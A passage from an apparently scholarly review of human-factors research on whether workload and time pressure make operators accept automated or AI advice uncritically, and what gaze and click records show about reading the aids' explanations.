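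Daly counted how many recommendations people accepted without separating good ones from bad, so the result also leaves open whether the busy group's additional acceptance was a mistake. If most of the recommendations were sound despite the warning, the group may have been right to use them.

### Army aviators and automation prompts

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army report, examined trust in automation and its use among 17 military aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators did all four tasks of a cockpit simulation in five-minute trials. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance on a task dropped too far. The automation was 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% reliable in the other half.

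Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial was significantly related to whether they followed prompts, whether they handed over tasks unprompted, or how long they left the automation on.

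This fits the third view well, but Ranes and colleagues did not show that workload caused the compliance. Each trial mixed easy and hard periods, and the researchers varied only their order, which had no effect on use of the automation. A prompt also appeared only when an aviator was already doing badly. Someone struggling with a task might both report a high workload and welcome help, even if being busy with other tasks played no part. Following a prompt also meant handing over a task, which is closer to pressing "Delegate" in Lehman's experiment than to accepting a verdict about an image.

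With 17 people, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, so the missing correlations do not show that trust was irrelevant either. The aviators also used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability, perhaps because five minutes was too short to form an opinion worth acting on. A larger sample and longer trials would both help. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), which used three 30-minute trials, people monitored worse when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, and trust again appeared to have little impact.

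### Where trust and acceptance move together

There is decent evidence against this view. Trust correlated with agreement in Lehman's experiment, and in Daly's the correlation between trust and use was 0.68. Much of Daly's correlation arises because the warning lowered both trust and use, but a rough estimate from his published averages and variances puts the correlation among people in the same condition at about 0.44. So people who trusted the system more tended to use it more, even when they had the same briefing and load. The 20-point rise in acceptance under load came on top of this relationship.

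An aid's errors also seem to affect people partly through their trust in it. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) describes an experiment in which people used an air traffic aid that was either perfect or 70% reliable. Trust statistically accounted for part of the effect of errors on whether people acted when the aid gave a signal, but not of their effect on whether people held back when it gave none. The experiment compared error rates, not workloads, so trust could well govern how people respond to a worsening aid but not how they respond to a second task.

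The evidence from Phillips and Madhavan's luggage screeners is mixed. In three of the four groups, trust and agreement with "knife" messages rose or fell together under distraction, but the group counting symbols agreed slightly more while trusting the aid less. The screeners also estimated how accurate the aid was when a bag did contain a knife. Their average estimate rose slightly with a visual second task, from 55% to 57%, and fell with an auditory one, from 57% to 50%. The small rise would be a change in belief as well as behaviour, although all four estimates were well below the aid's actual accuracy of 70%.

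A larger study by Pearson and colleagues bears only on trust. Each of 126 students chose a route for a military convoy after a map and an intelligence officer had recommended different ones. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. But everyone had the same task, so students who found the map confusing might have both worked harder and trusted it less. The workload scale also had low internal consistency, with a reliability coefficient of 0.49.

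### What the questionnaires can miss

Like Lehman's, all these trust scores come from people who had stopped working. Daly's participants answered after the simulation, and the Army aviators answered after each trial. In Sato's first experiment, the questionnaire came halfway through each block, but participants still had to stop using the joystick to answer it. If trust rises only for the few seconds when an operator needs an answer, none of these studies would detect it. Lehman's participant who trusted the aid more because of a lack of attention suggests this kind of brief change.

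The wording of the trust questionnaire may matter as much as its timing. Sato's questionnaire includes statements about whether the aid helps the person do well, such as "The automated aid's advice reliably helps me perform well." Someone who has just struggled with a difficult target might score this lower even if she thinks the aid is as accurate as ever. Participants in the 2022 paper also completed a second questionnaire about the system itself, with statements such as "The system is dependable." Their answers to that one gave no substantial evidence that load affected trust. Sato and colleagues think the two questionnaires measure different things. They are probably right, but then the fall in trust depends on which questionnaire is used. The Army researchers used the second, so they may have missed whatever the first measures.

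The evidence for lower trust is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. Much of it comes from one group of researchers, who tested students on the same simulation with a signalling system of the same reliability. Sato's two experiments had usable data from 38 and 34 people, and some of the later papers reanalyse earlier data. Twenty minutes of a hard tracking task may not change a pilot's opinion of a warning system used for years.

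### Does load raise trust?

The effect of load on trust varies. Load seems most likely to lower trust when people are new to an imperfect system, have nothing at stake and have not been told to neglect the task the system supports. Even then, trust falls by only about three to five points on a scale that spans 55 points. Trust stayed level when people had a strict tracking target, and load did not significantly change it in Daly's experiment, whether or not people had reason to doubt the system. The threat of a repeat session may have raised trust, but one small study with a weak manipulation of load is limited evidence.

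Operators under load can therefore accept more recommendations without trusting the automation more, at least when they have doubts about it and the manual alternative takes more work. Following the automation while busy is thus not enough to show that an operator trusted it too much. Busy operators may still overtrust, because overtrust depends on the level of trust, not on whether load raised it. For example, an hour of hard tracking might lower an operator's estimate of a 70% reliable system's accuracy from 95% to 90%, and she would still overtrust the system.

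## Whether time pressure and a second task make people accept wrong advice

In Daly's study, busier participants accepted more recommendations from a system they doubted, but Daly did not count how many of these were wrong. Even if they did accept more wrong advice, the reason would be unclear, because being busy may make operators more willing to accept all advice or less able to tell right advice from wrong.

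Suppose an aid chooses between two options 100 times and is right 80 times. With plenty of time, an operator accepts 72 of the right recommendations and eight of the wrong ones, so she makes 84 correct decisions. Under time pressure, she accepts 11 of the wrong ones. If she has only become more willing to agree, she might also accept 76 of the right ones and make 85 correct decisions. Her discrimination (d′) then stays at about 1.5, while her bias (c) moves from −0.5 to −0.9. If she has instead become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, she might accept only 64 of the right ones and make 73 correct decisions. In that case her bias hardly changes, but d′ falls to 0.7.

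A researcher who counted only the wrong advice would see the same rise in both cases, from 8 to 11. But only the second operator needs more time or less work, because the first has lost nothing overall.

### Twelve seconds to choose a vehicle

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice between uncrewed vehicles. The better vehicle depended on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and route conditions such as rain could alter the figures.

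*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the task, in which the aid goes wrong by leaving out one of the conditions or miscalculating its effect. The fuller display shows the aid's calculations as bar graphs, so a participant can catch an omission by noticing that a symbol on the map is missing from the graph. Some correct recommendations also contain an error too small to change the choice, so finding an error is not enough to show that the advice is wrong.

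Tatasciore and Loft's participants, who had to compare a map with three graphs, used the automated aid less accurately and rated their workload higher when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. A display with more information improved accuracy and raised trust, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter time limit. They conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the additional information.

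The drop in accuracy suggests poorer judgement more than a readiness to agree. An operator who accepted every recommendation from the invented aid above would still make 80 correct decisions, only four fewer than when she had plenty of time. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that Tatasciore and Loft's participants detected fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter limit. So they accepted more wrong advice, but either poorer judgement or a readiness to agree could explain that.

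Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) put people under pressure with a second task. They report that this also made people's use of the aid less accurate, and that the fuller display again did not offset the loss of accuracy.

It is harder to say whether the fuller display helped people with a second task to judge the advice or only made them trust it and agree with it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes these two earlier experiments, on time limits and on a second task, as showing both better discrimination and a stronger bias towards agreeing. But it describes each experiment as a whole, so the better discrimination could have come mainly from decisions people made without a second task.

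In pooled results from six of the group's experiments, the fuller display raised trust and led people to accept more correct advice, but it did not reliably help them reject wrong advice. If people under time pressure catch fewer errors, this kind of display probably does little to protect them.

### Searching images against the clock

The clearest evidence that time pressure makes people follow a machine comes from simulated target spotting. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* recounts that Rice and Keller (2009) found people under time pressure complied with a diagnostic aid more than people who had more time. In a companion experiment with simulated drone images, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) also varied the aid's reliability. Time pressure again made people depend on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable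 but worsened it when reliability was low.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such benefit from time pressure in either of their two experiments. They gave people 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, either alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter time made decisions worse with or without an aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter time made decisions worse only for people working alone. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

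Later researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from Rieger and Manzey's work. Salatino and colleagues cite the luggage experiments as a sign that time pressure may increase over-reliance, because people agreed with many wrong recommendations. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on an aid when time is short. Anyone who always agreed with the aid would be as accurate as it is, so people who do worse than their aid must be rejecting some right advice, though they may also be accepting plenty of wrong advice.

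Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested 45 people who had either five or ten seconds per bag. Participants uncovered the X-ray image bit by bit with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it each person inspected. For half the session, an aid that was right 85% of the time displayed its result first.

Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. The aid did not significantly change the size of this drop, and the researchers found no evidence that people depended on it more when time was short.

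The types of mistake support that reading. In each block of 60 bags, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon. People who leaned on it more heavily should mainly have raised more false alarms. Instead, time pressure increased missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. (Some of the missed weapons may be a product of the rules, since running out of time counted as answering that the bag was safe.)

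When a bag contained no weapon, hurried participants also uncovered less of the image, whether or not they had the aid. If everyone in the study had been given an aid, these shorter searches might have looked like overtrust. The aid also shortened searches of these bags, but its effect was not clearly larger for people in a hurry.

Participants had little reason to depend on this aid, because they were right more often than it was when they had ten seconds and almost as often when they had five. Rieger and colleagues also note that earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to follow the automated advice. This seems a plausible reason for the conflict with Rice's results, since people can still form an opinion about an image after seeing a quarter of it, but have only the aid to rely on if they have barely seen it.

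A highly reliable aid can offset some of the effects of time pressure. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure worsened the performance of unaided participants but not of those with a highly reliable aid. People searched less when they were short of time and when they had the aid, and Rieger and Manzey interpret this as a sign that they followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. Yet the aid alone would have done better than the people using it at both levels of time pressure, so even they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

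People in a hurry may also ask for more advice. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, 2009) describes a simulation of military strike planning in which time pressure changed towards the end of the mission. Participants used the automation significantly more often under pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. People who use automation more often might still check each answer as carefully as before.

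### Cues that are costly to refuse

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) varied the form of the advice but not the time available. Their experiment still helps to explain why wrong advice might be harder to reject under time pressure. Fifty-six people searched a room containing 48 objects for one they had just seen. They did some searches unaided and others with an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the wearer's view. The headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its position, or a picture of it. For half the participants, the cue indicated the wrong object on 17% of trials.

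The arrow and the map helped people more than the picture did when the cue was correct. But people also blindly followed the most effective cue more often when it was wrong.

Warden and colleagues estimate the time for an unaided search as *a* + *nT*/2, where *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time it takes to dismiss each one, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. They divide by two because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half the objects. A correct arrow reduces the total to *a* + *T*, because the person has only one object to inspect.

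Anyone who doesn't follow the arrow has to search the room. In an earlier experiment, the group estimated *T* at about a third of a second, so searching a room of 48 objects would add roughly eight seconds. An operator with a deadline or a second task would presumably find those seconds harder to spare.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Studies of people advised by AI suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on whether people decide before they see the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises experiments by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which people made a decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. They were less likely to change their minds and accept it when they had less time, the opposite of what Rice and colleagues found.

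Rastogi and colleagues (2022) studied people who predicted students' performance with an AI's help. Rosbach and colleagues report that time limits made these people less able to move away from the AI's suggestion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* explains both results by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial piece of information. People short of time stay close to the AI's answer if they saw it first, and to their own if they had already decided.

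If that is right, an employer could make hurried staff less likely to accept wrong advice by asking for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. Staff would probably reject more right advice too, which would do more harm than good if the AI were much more accurate than they were.

Rieger and Manzey's luggage screeners fit this account less well. When they inspected the bag before receiving advice, the aid protected them from the effects of time pressure, so they must have made some use of it. They may have been more open to advice because they had not yet committed themselves to an answer. The timing of the pressure could also matter, because people who hurry their inspection have a weak opinion and good reason to listen, whereas people who have to hurry after the advice arrives have little chance to reconsider.

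In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared three arrangements under time pressure: advice before a first decision, advice after it, and a mixture that sometimes included no advice. People responded faster when advice came first and were about as accurate as with the other arrangements. This is a reasonable argument for showing advice first when seconds matter, although people could accept wrong advice more often without their overall accuracy falling.

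### Pathologists with a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence, because their 28 participants worked in pathology and most had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI, which showed its estimate, the cells it had detected and an explanation. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

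The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, a participant who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Nineteen of these switches happened with the countdown and 19 without it.

The counts were equal, but the rates may have differed. Wrong advice can cause a harmful switch only if the participant's first answer was right. Participants working alone were less accurate under the countdown, with an average error of 15.3 percentage points compared with 13.6 without it. If they therefore had fewer right answers to switch from, 19 switches would be a higher rate. Some switches may also not have been caused by the AI, since people's estimates of the same image vary between occasions. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have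 shown how many switches to expect by chance.

The countdown led participants to give the AI's estimate more weight. Rosbach and colleagues calculated this weight as |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|), where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the final one. The weight is zero if the person ignored the AI and one if they adopted its answer. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

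If a pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 60%, a weight of 0.48 on the AI's estimate gives a final answer of about 39%, and a weight of 0.54 gives about 42%. Both are well above 25%, so the researchers would count either one as a switch. This may be why time pressure changed the weight given to the advice without changing the number of harmful switches.

Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. Among the harmful switches, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Their conclusion seems premature, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. If the cases are treated as independent, the difference is about 1.35 times its standard error, whereas researchers usually look for a ratio of about two.

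Despite their heavier reliance on the AI, participants working under the countdown were more accurate with it than without it, with an average error of 12.2 points compared with 15.3. The researchers add that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from having many cases to get through, which may affect them differently from a clock on the screen.

### Drone operators with four seconds

Salatino and colleagues set tighter time limits for 36 military cadets and officers, who played drone pilots deciding whether to attack. Participants had 15 or four seconds, and in some blocks an AI gave its recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario. The researchers expected the shorter limit to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions.

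The study reports no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often participants attacked. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where the choice was morally difficult.

However, the percentage of attacks is a poor measure of whether people followed the AI. If the AI recommended attacking in half the difficult scenarios and holding back in the others, participants could have followed it much more often under the shorter time limit without changing that percentage.

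Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had four seconds to decide than when they had 15, with average ratings of 70.8 and 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. But those averages combine decisions made with and without the AI, and people could feel less responsible for any decision they had to rush.

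*Raising the Stakes* (2025) measured how long people chose to spend on each decision. People rejected more of an AI's advice, both right and wrong, when they took longer to decide. That fits the idea that haste makes people more likely to agree. But the researchers did not set the decision times, so people may have taken longer over some decisions because they already doubted the advice.

The same study found signs that people deferred to wrong advice more when the stakes were higher. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people deferred to wrong advice less when the bonus was larger. Perhaps higher stakes lead people to check the AI's advice if they can see how to, and to rely on it if they can't.

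### Language models and the burden of advice

Few experiments have varied time limits or added a second task while a language model gave advice. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) offers indirect evidence from 34 finance professionals who used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a complicated valuation. The researchers estimated mental load from the transcripts, separating intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from how information is presented.

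Extraneous load had the strongest negative association with work quality, about three times as strong as that of intrinsic load. Using more AI-generated content was associated with better work and seems to have offset part of the harm from load, so busy professionals may have had good reason to rely on the model. But an association with overall quality cannot show how much wrong content they accepted. Also, less experienced participants suffered most from load but were not the ones who increased their use of AI content most.

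The model also added load. The strongest predictor of a decline in quality was the model switching the conversation to another task. Lehman's aid could not do this because it displayed a few fixed lines and waited.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites work by You and colleagues, who found that people took less algorithmic advice when it was more of a burden to process. This could help explain why load seems to increase acceptance in some studies and reduce it in others. An operator busy with another task saves effort by accepting the advice, but if the burden comes from reconciling the advice with her own view, she can save effort by keeping her first answer.

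### Right and wrong advice compared

The table shows how having less time or more to do affected people's acceptance of right and wrong advice. "Unclear" marks cases where an overall result does not show the effect for each kind of advice.

| Study | Time limit or second task | Reliability of the aid | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 s instead of 25 s | Imperfect | More | Unclear |
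| Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft | Second task | Imperfect | Unclear; less accurate use of the aid | Unclear |
| Rice and colleagues | Time pressure | High or low | Probably more, since dependence rose | Probably less |
| Rieger and Manzey (luggage) | 4.5 s instead of 9 s | High or low | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 s instead of 10 s | 85% | No sign of greater dependence | Unclear; accuracy fell |
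| Rieger and Manzey (medical images) | Time pressure | High | Unclear; people searched less | Unclear |
| Cao and colleagues | Less time, with advice after a first decision | Unclear | Probably less, since people changed their minds less | Probably more |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 s countdown | Accurate on about half the images | Same number of harmful switches; more weight on advice | Unclear |
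| Salatino and colleagues | 4 s instead of 15 s | Unclear | Unclear; no effect on attacks | Unclear |
| Phillips and Madhavan | Second task | 70% | Unclear; more agreement with "knife" messages in three of four groups | Unclear |
| Daly | About 2.5 times as many forces | In doubt for half the participants | Unclear; more acceptance among those with doubts | Unclear |

Time limits fairly often make decisions worse, but they do not consistently make people follow automated advice. Dependence increased most clearly in Rice's experiments, where the pressure was probably severe. The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave advice only slightly more weight, and people who had already made up their minds used it less.

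When an experiment includes few wrong recommendations, it is hard to measure how often people accept them, which is the most important result. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, each participant saw 120 images with the aid's recommendations, only 18 of which were wrong, including 16 false alarms. The experiment could easily miss a modest change in how often people accepted the errors. Researchers could use a less reliable aid to collect more errors, but people would then have more reason to check it.

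There is less evidence on second tasks than on time limits, and it is harder to interpret. Daly gave people more of the same work rather than a second task, and Phillips and Madhavan's screeners could not look at the image again once the advice appeared. A finding that a second task has no effect on acceptance is also weak evidence unless people kept up their performance on that task, because they can neglect it to examine the advice.

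## What gaze and click records show about reading the supporting information

Counts of accepted advice cannot show whether busy people skip the supporting information, because an operator who accepts wrong advice may have read the reasons for it carefully or never looked at them. Researchers can learn more by recording what she looked at before she answered, either by following her gaze with an eye tracker or by hiding each piece of information until she clicks on it.

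### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates where on the screen a person is looking, typically at least 60 times a second. Software sorts these estimates into fixations, when the eyes stay almost still, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), a study of online shopping, counts a fixation when the eyes move at less than 30 degrees a second for at least 80 milliseconds. Researchers mark out areas of the display, such as the verdict and the image. They calculate the dwell time and number of fixations for each area, and can also see the order in which the person looked at the areas.

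Suppose one of Lehman's tank spotters looks at the verdict "Tank Present" for 0.4 seconds, searches the image for six seconds and clicks "Tank" without looking at the lines of text that give the reasons. The record would show that she skipped the reasons on that image and read the verdict before she searched. She may therefore have been looking for a tank to confirm the verdict.

Gaze is better evidence that someone did not read a text than that she did. Lehman's two-line display takes about four seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so a participant who looks at it for half a second has not read it in full, though she may recognise a stock sentence. If she looks at it for four seconds, she may have understood every word, or she may have been thinking about the target on the other screen. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) note in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that long fixations generally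 accompany deeper thought, but can also accompany a difficult search or daydreaming.

Gaze records are also limited by the accuracy of the eye tracker. Two of the studies in this section used trackers accurate to between half a degree and one degree. At 60 centimetres from the screen, one degree covers about a centimetre, which is enough for two lines of ordinary text. If the reasons sit directly below the verdict, such a tracker can easily record a look at one as a look at the other.

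Gaze is also a poor guide to whether a decision was right. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from participants' eye movements whether they had answered a true-or-false question correctly. Most of the models were right about 79% of the time, but participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly, so a model that always predicted a correct answer would have done as well. This accuracy therefore does not by itself support the researchers' view that gaze carries robust information about correctness. On AUC, a measure that such a constant guess cannot inflate, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

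### Fewer looks and more trust

Researchers often treat gaze as a measure of trust too, assuming that people watch a machine less when they trust it more. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues built this assumption into their scoring in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. In their study, 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did all four tasks of the cockpit battery at once. Software estimated each aviator's workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate rose too high, the software either took over a task without asking or suggested that the aviator hand it over. The software scored about 80% on most tasks when it was in control.

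Vogl and colleagues counted time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of distrust. For the fuel task, this measure averaged about 26% when the software took over automatically and 13% when the aviators decided whether to hand over the task. The researchers conclude that voluntary handovers build trust, but the aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire hardly differed between the two arrangements. On a seven-point scale, they rated the system's performance at 4.0 when it took over automatically and 4.2 when they decided, and their understanding of it at 5.1 in both cases.

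The extra looking may reflect distrust that the questionnaire did not detect. It could also occur without any difference in trust, because an aviator who may get the fuel tanks back without warning has a practical reason to watch them, however good the software is.

In the shopping study, 72 participants bought products with the help of a chat assistant that sometimes filled the cart for them. When the assistant acted for people and gave its reasons, those who looked at the chat more also tended to trust it more. When it acted but only briefly stated what it was doing, the relationship was flat or slightly negative. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* describes this pattern without formally testing it, and suggests that people may look at the chat for reassurance in the first case and out of vigilance in the second.

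Karpinsky and colleagues found that a harder tracking task can also make operators both look less and trust less. So if an eye tracker showed an operator ignoring the reasons for a recommendation, that would be evidence about her attention, but we still wouldn't know whether she trusted the aid.

### An extra panel for aviators

In half the blocks of the Army study, the aviators had an extra panel that displayed their estimated workload and the limits at which the software would take over a task or give it back. They could also partly adjust how it made those decisions. In the other blocks they had only a row of switches, one for each task. In the voluntary blocks, a switch turned red when the software suggested handing that task over. The red switch was the recommendation, and the panel was the supporting information that explained it. The aviators had to track a drifting target and do three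 other tasks, so their situation was quite close to Lehman's.

Vogl and colleagues' averages do not support their conclusion that the panel raised workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking, or their advice that designers leave such panels out when demands are high. The table below combines the voluntary and automatic handovers.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
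| Workload rating after each block (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rating during the block (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for monitoring the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding of the current situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Anticipation of what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Returns of gaze to the tracking task | 3.6 | 2.9 |
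| Returns of gaze to the fuel task | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The aviators did not report a higher workload with the panel. The conclusion that it harmed them comes from a combined analysis of ten measures, in which multitasking efficiency and the monitoring of the lights mattered most, but the averages for both were better with the panel. The report also states that aviators anticipated events better without the panel, although their average anticipation score was more than twice as high with it. The averages match the report's text only for understanding, which dropped with the panel.

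Either the table or the interpretation must have a sign reversed. The combined analysis used principal components, which are weighted combinations of several measures. Their positive direction is arbitrary, so it would be easy to read one backwards. Until someone finds the error, the study is poor evidence that supporting information overloads busy operators.

The evidence for a change in scanning is stronger, since the text matches the averages. With the panel on the screen, the aviators looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often, and both differences were statistically significant. Some of those looks probably went to the panel instead. If so, the aviators were not ignoring the panel, and looking at it took attention away from their other work.

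But that is an inference from where the aviators looked less. The gaze measures that Vogl and colleagues tabulate cover the four tasks and the overall spread of gaze across the screen. They don't include dwell time for the panel, so they cannot show whether an aviator read it, glanced at it when something moved, or stopped looking at it after the first minute. The layout was well suited to measuring this, because the switches were in the lower left corner of the screen and the panel was on the right, far enough apart for any eye tracker to distinguish them. The researchers could check their recordings to see where the aviators looked between a switch turning red and their decision to press it.

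### Reasons for rerouting a convoy

Julia Wright recorded people's eye movements in two experiments that asked whether showing busy operators a machine's reasons would stop them from accepting its advice uncritically. She reports the experiments in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) and, with her colleagues, in the 2017 Army report.

Participants supervised a convoy of their own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. As the convoy approached possible trouble, such as dense fog or heavy traffic, a program called RoboLeader suggested a different route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. RoboLeader was right 66% of the time. Participants could judge its suggestions using a map with icons for possible hazards and messages from a commander about whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Meanwhile, they had to search the vehicles'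 camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation. Everyone had this second visual task, so there was no comparison with routing alone.

Wright assigned each person to one of three levels of reasoning:

- At level 1, RoboLeader recommended a change of route and gave no reason.
- At level 2, it also gave its reason.
- At level 3, it added the time at which it had received the information behind that reason, so that the participant could judge whether it was out of date.

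Sixty people completed the first experiment, in which the map showed hazards only on the current route. Wright and colleagues measured complacency mainly by how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Those who received reasons at level 2 were less complacent than those at level 1. At level 3, people became more complacent again, chose worse routes, and calibrated their trust less well.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters a good deal for Lehman's conjecture. The two groups had the same map, cameras and commander, and differed only in whether RoboLeader gave reasons for its advice. If those reasons changed how people responded to wrong advice, at least some people must have read them while searching camera feeds for threats. A second visual task does not always stop people from using supporting information.

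One reason may be that these explanations were worth reading. If RoboLeader cited fog and the commander had just reported that the fog had lifted, the participant had grounds to reject the suggestion. Lehman's participants could not use a line about traffic patterns in this way. Wright also reports that the reasons increased neither response time nor workload in this experiment.

In the dissertation, Wright attributes the setback at level 3 to ambiguity. A participant who learns that a report of fog is 20 minutes old still doesn't know whether the fog has gone, and may decide that RoboLeader can judge better. Wright and colleagues had predicted the setback because they expected too much information to overwhelm people. The workload results somewhat favour ambiguity as the explanation, because overloaded participants should have found the task harder than they did.

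In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the suggested route as well as the current one. The reasons had little effect on complacency this time, presumably because participants could compare the routes for themselves. Overall, participants rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions than those in the first experiment had. The information about timing again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants who received it performed worse and decided faster.

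Those shorter times are the closest Wright's results come to showing that people skipped text. The level 3 messages were slightly longer than the level 1 messages, so reading them in full should have taken a little more time. Some people may have stopped reading, while others may have read everything and then deliberated less. Before running the experiments, Wright and colleagues had proposed interpreting short decision times as a sign of less deliberation.

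The eye tracker could have helped to decide between these, but Wright used it to measure mental workload. She chose the number of fixations, their average length and pupil diameter, which show roughly how hard a participant was working but not whether the participant looked at RoboLeader's message. Even dwell time on the message window would have left some doubt, because the suggestion and the reason for it arrived in the same message.

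### Gaze during AI-assisted decisions

Studies of AI advice have measured gaze more directly, although under easier conditions. Sun and colleagues asked 54 people to judge whether factual claims were true or false, with a passage of evidence for each claim. Each participant judged four claims without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with wrong advice. The researchers describe no time limit or second task.

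People made fewer fixations on the claim and its evidence when they had correct advice than when they had none. They looked at this material more when the advice was wrong than when it was correct. So the AI's answer seems to have shortened their reading unless they found something doubtful about it.

Reading less did little harm. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly after wrong advice had agreed with the AI. This happened on about 18% of trials with wrong advice, while people working alone were wrong on 22% of theirs. Correct advice did not help either: people answered 77% of questions correctly with it and 78% alone. None of these differences was statistically significant. The advice did raise confidence, from 5.2 on a seven-point scale to 5.9 when it was correct and 5.8 when it was wrong. The answers show no sign that wrong advice misled anyone,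 though a researcher who saw only the shorter reading times and higher confidence might well have diagnosed overtrust.

In the shopping study, the assistant made only brief statements to half the participants. For the other half, it also previewed what would happen and explained why, for example by mentioning the price or delivery time. When the assistant was only recommending products, the explanations led people to look at the chat for about 4.7 seconds longer per task, enough to read about 19 words at four words a second. The increase was larger when the assistant acted on people's behalf.

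These shoppers therefore probably read at least some of the explanation. They also had two or three minutes for each task and nothing else to do. The area the researchers marked out contained the whole chat, so the figures can't show how the shoppers divided the extra time between the recommendation and the reasons.

The explanations had a mixed effect on checking. When the assistant acted by itself, people who received reasons looked at the updated cart or controls about a third of a second sooner. But they moved their eyes between the chat and the controls about 30% less often, and they were no less likely to reverse the assistant's choices. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* describes this as more streamlined supervision. It might also mean that reading the reasons took the place of some checking. The number of reversals cannot decide the matter, because a shopper may undo a choice that was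 a mistake or simply change her mind about what she wants. (The questionnaire results from this study also need some caution, since one of the average ratings is 5.18 on what is supposed to be a five-point scale.)

Nagendran and colleagues (2024) recorded where physicians looked when an AI gave them safe and unsafe recommendations. According to the shopping study's review of research on clinical advice, unsafe recommendations consistently attracted attention, but several types of explanation did not attract more attention or improve the decision. Together with the results from Sun and colleagues, this suggests that people who doubt a recommendation may turn to the raw evidence rather than the AI's explanation. That would be sensible if they suspect that the explanation is wrong for the same reason as the recommendation.

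### Readings opened before a diagnosis

Click records avoid the problem of precision because the operator has to ask for each item separately. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used this method in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault and the participant sent a repair order. The display hid each reading that could confirm or refute the diagnosis, such as a tank level or flow rate, until the participant clicked on it, and then showed it for ten seconds.

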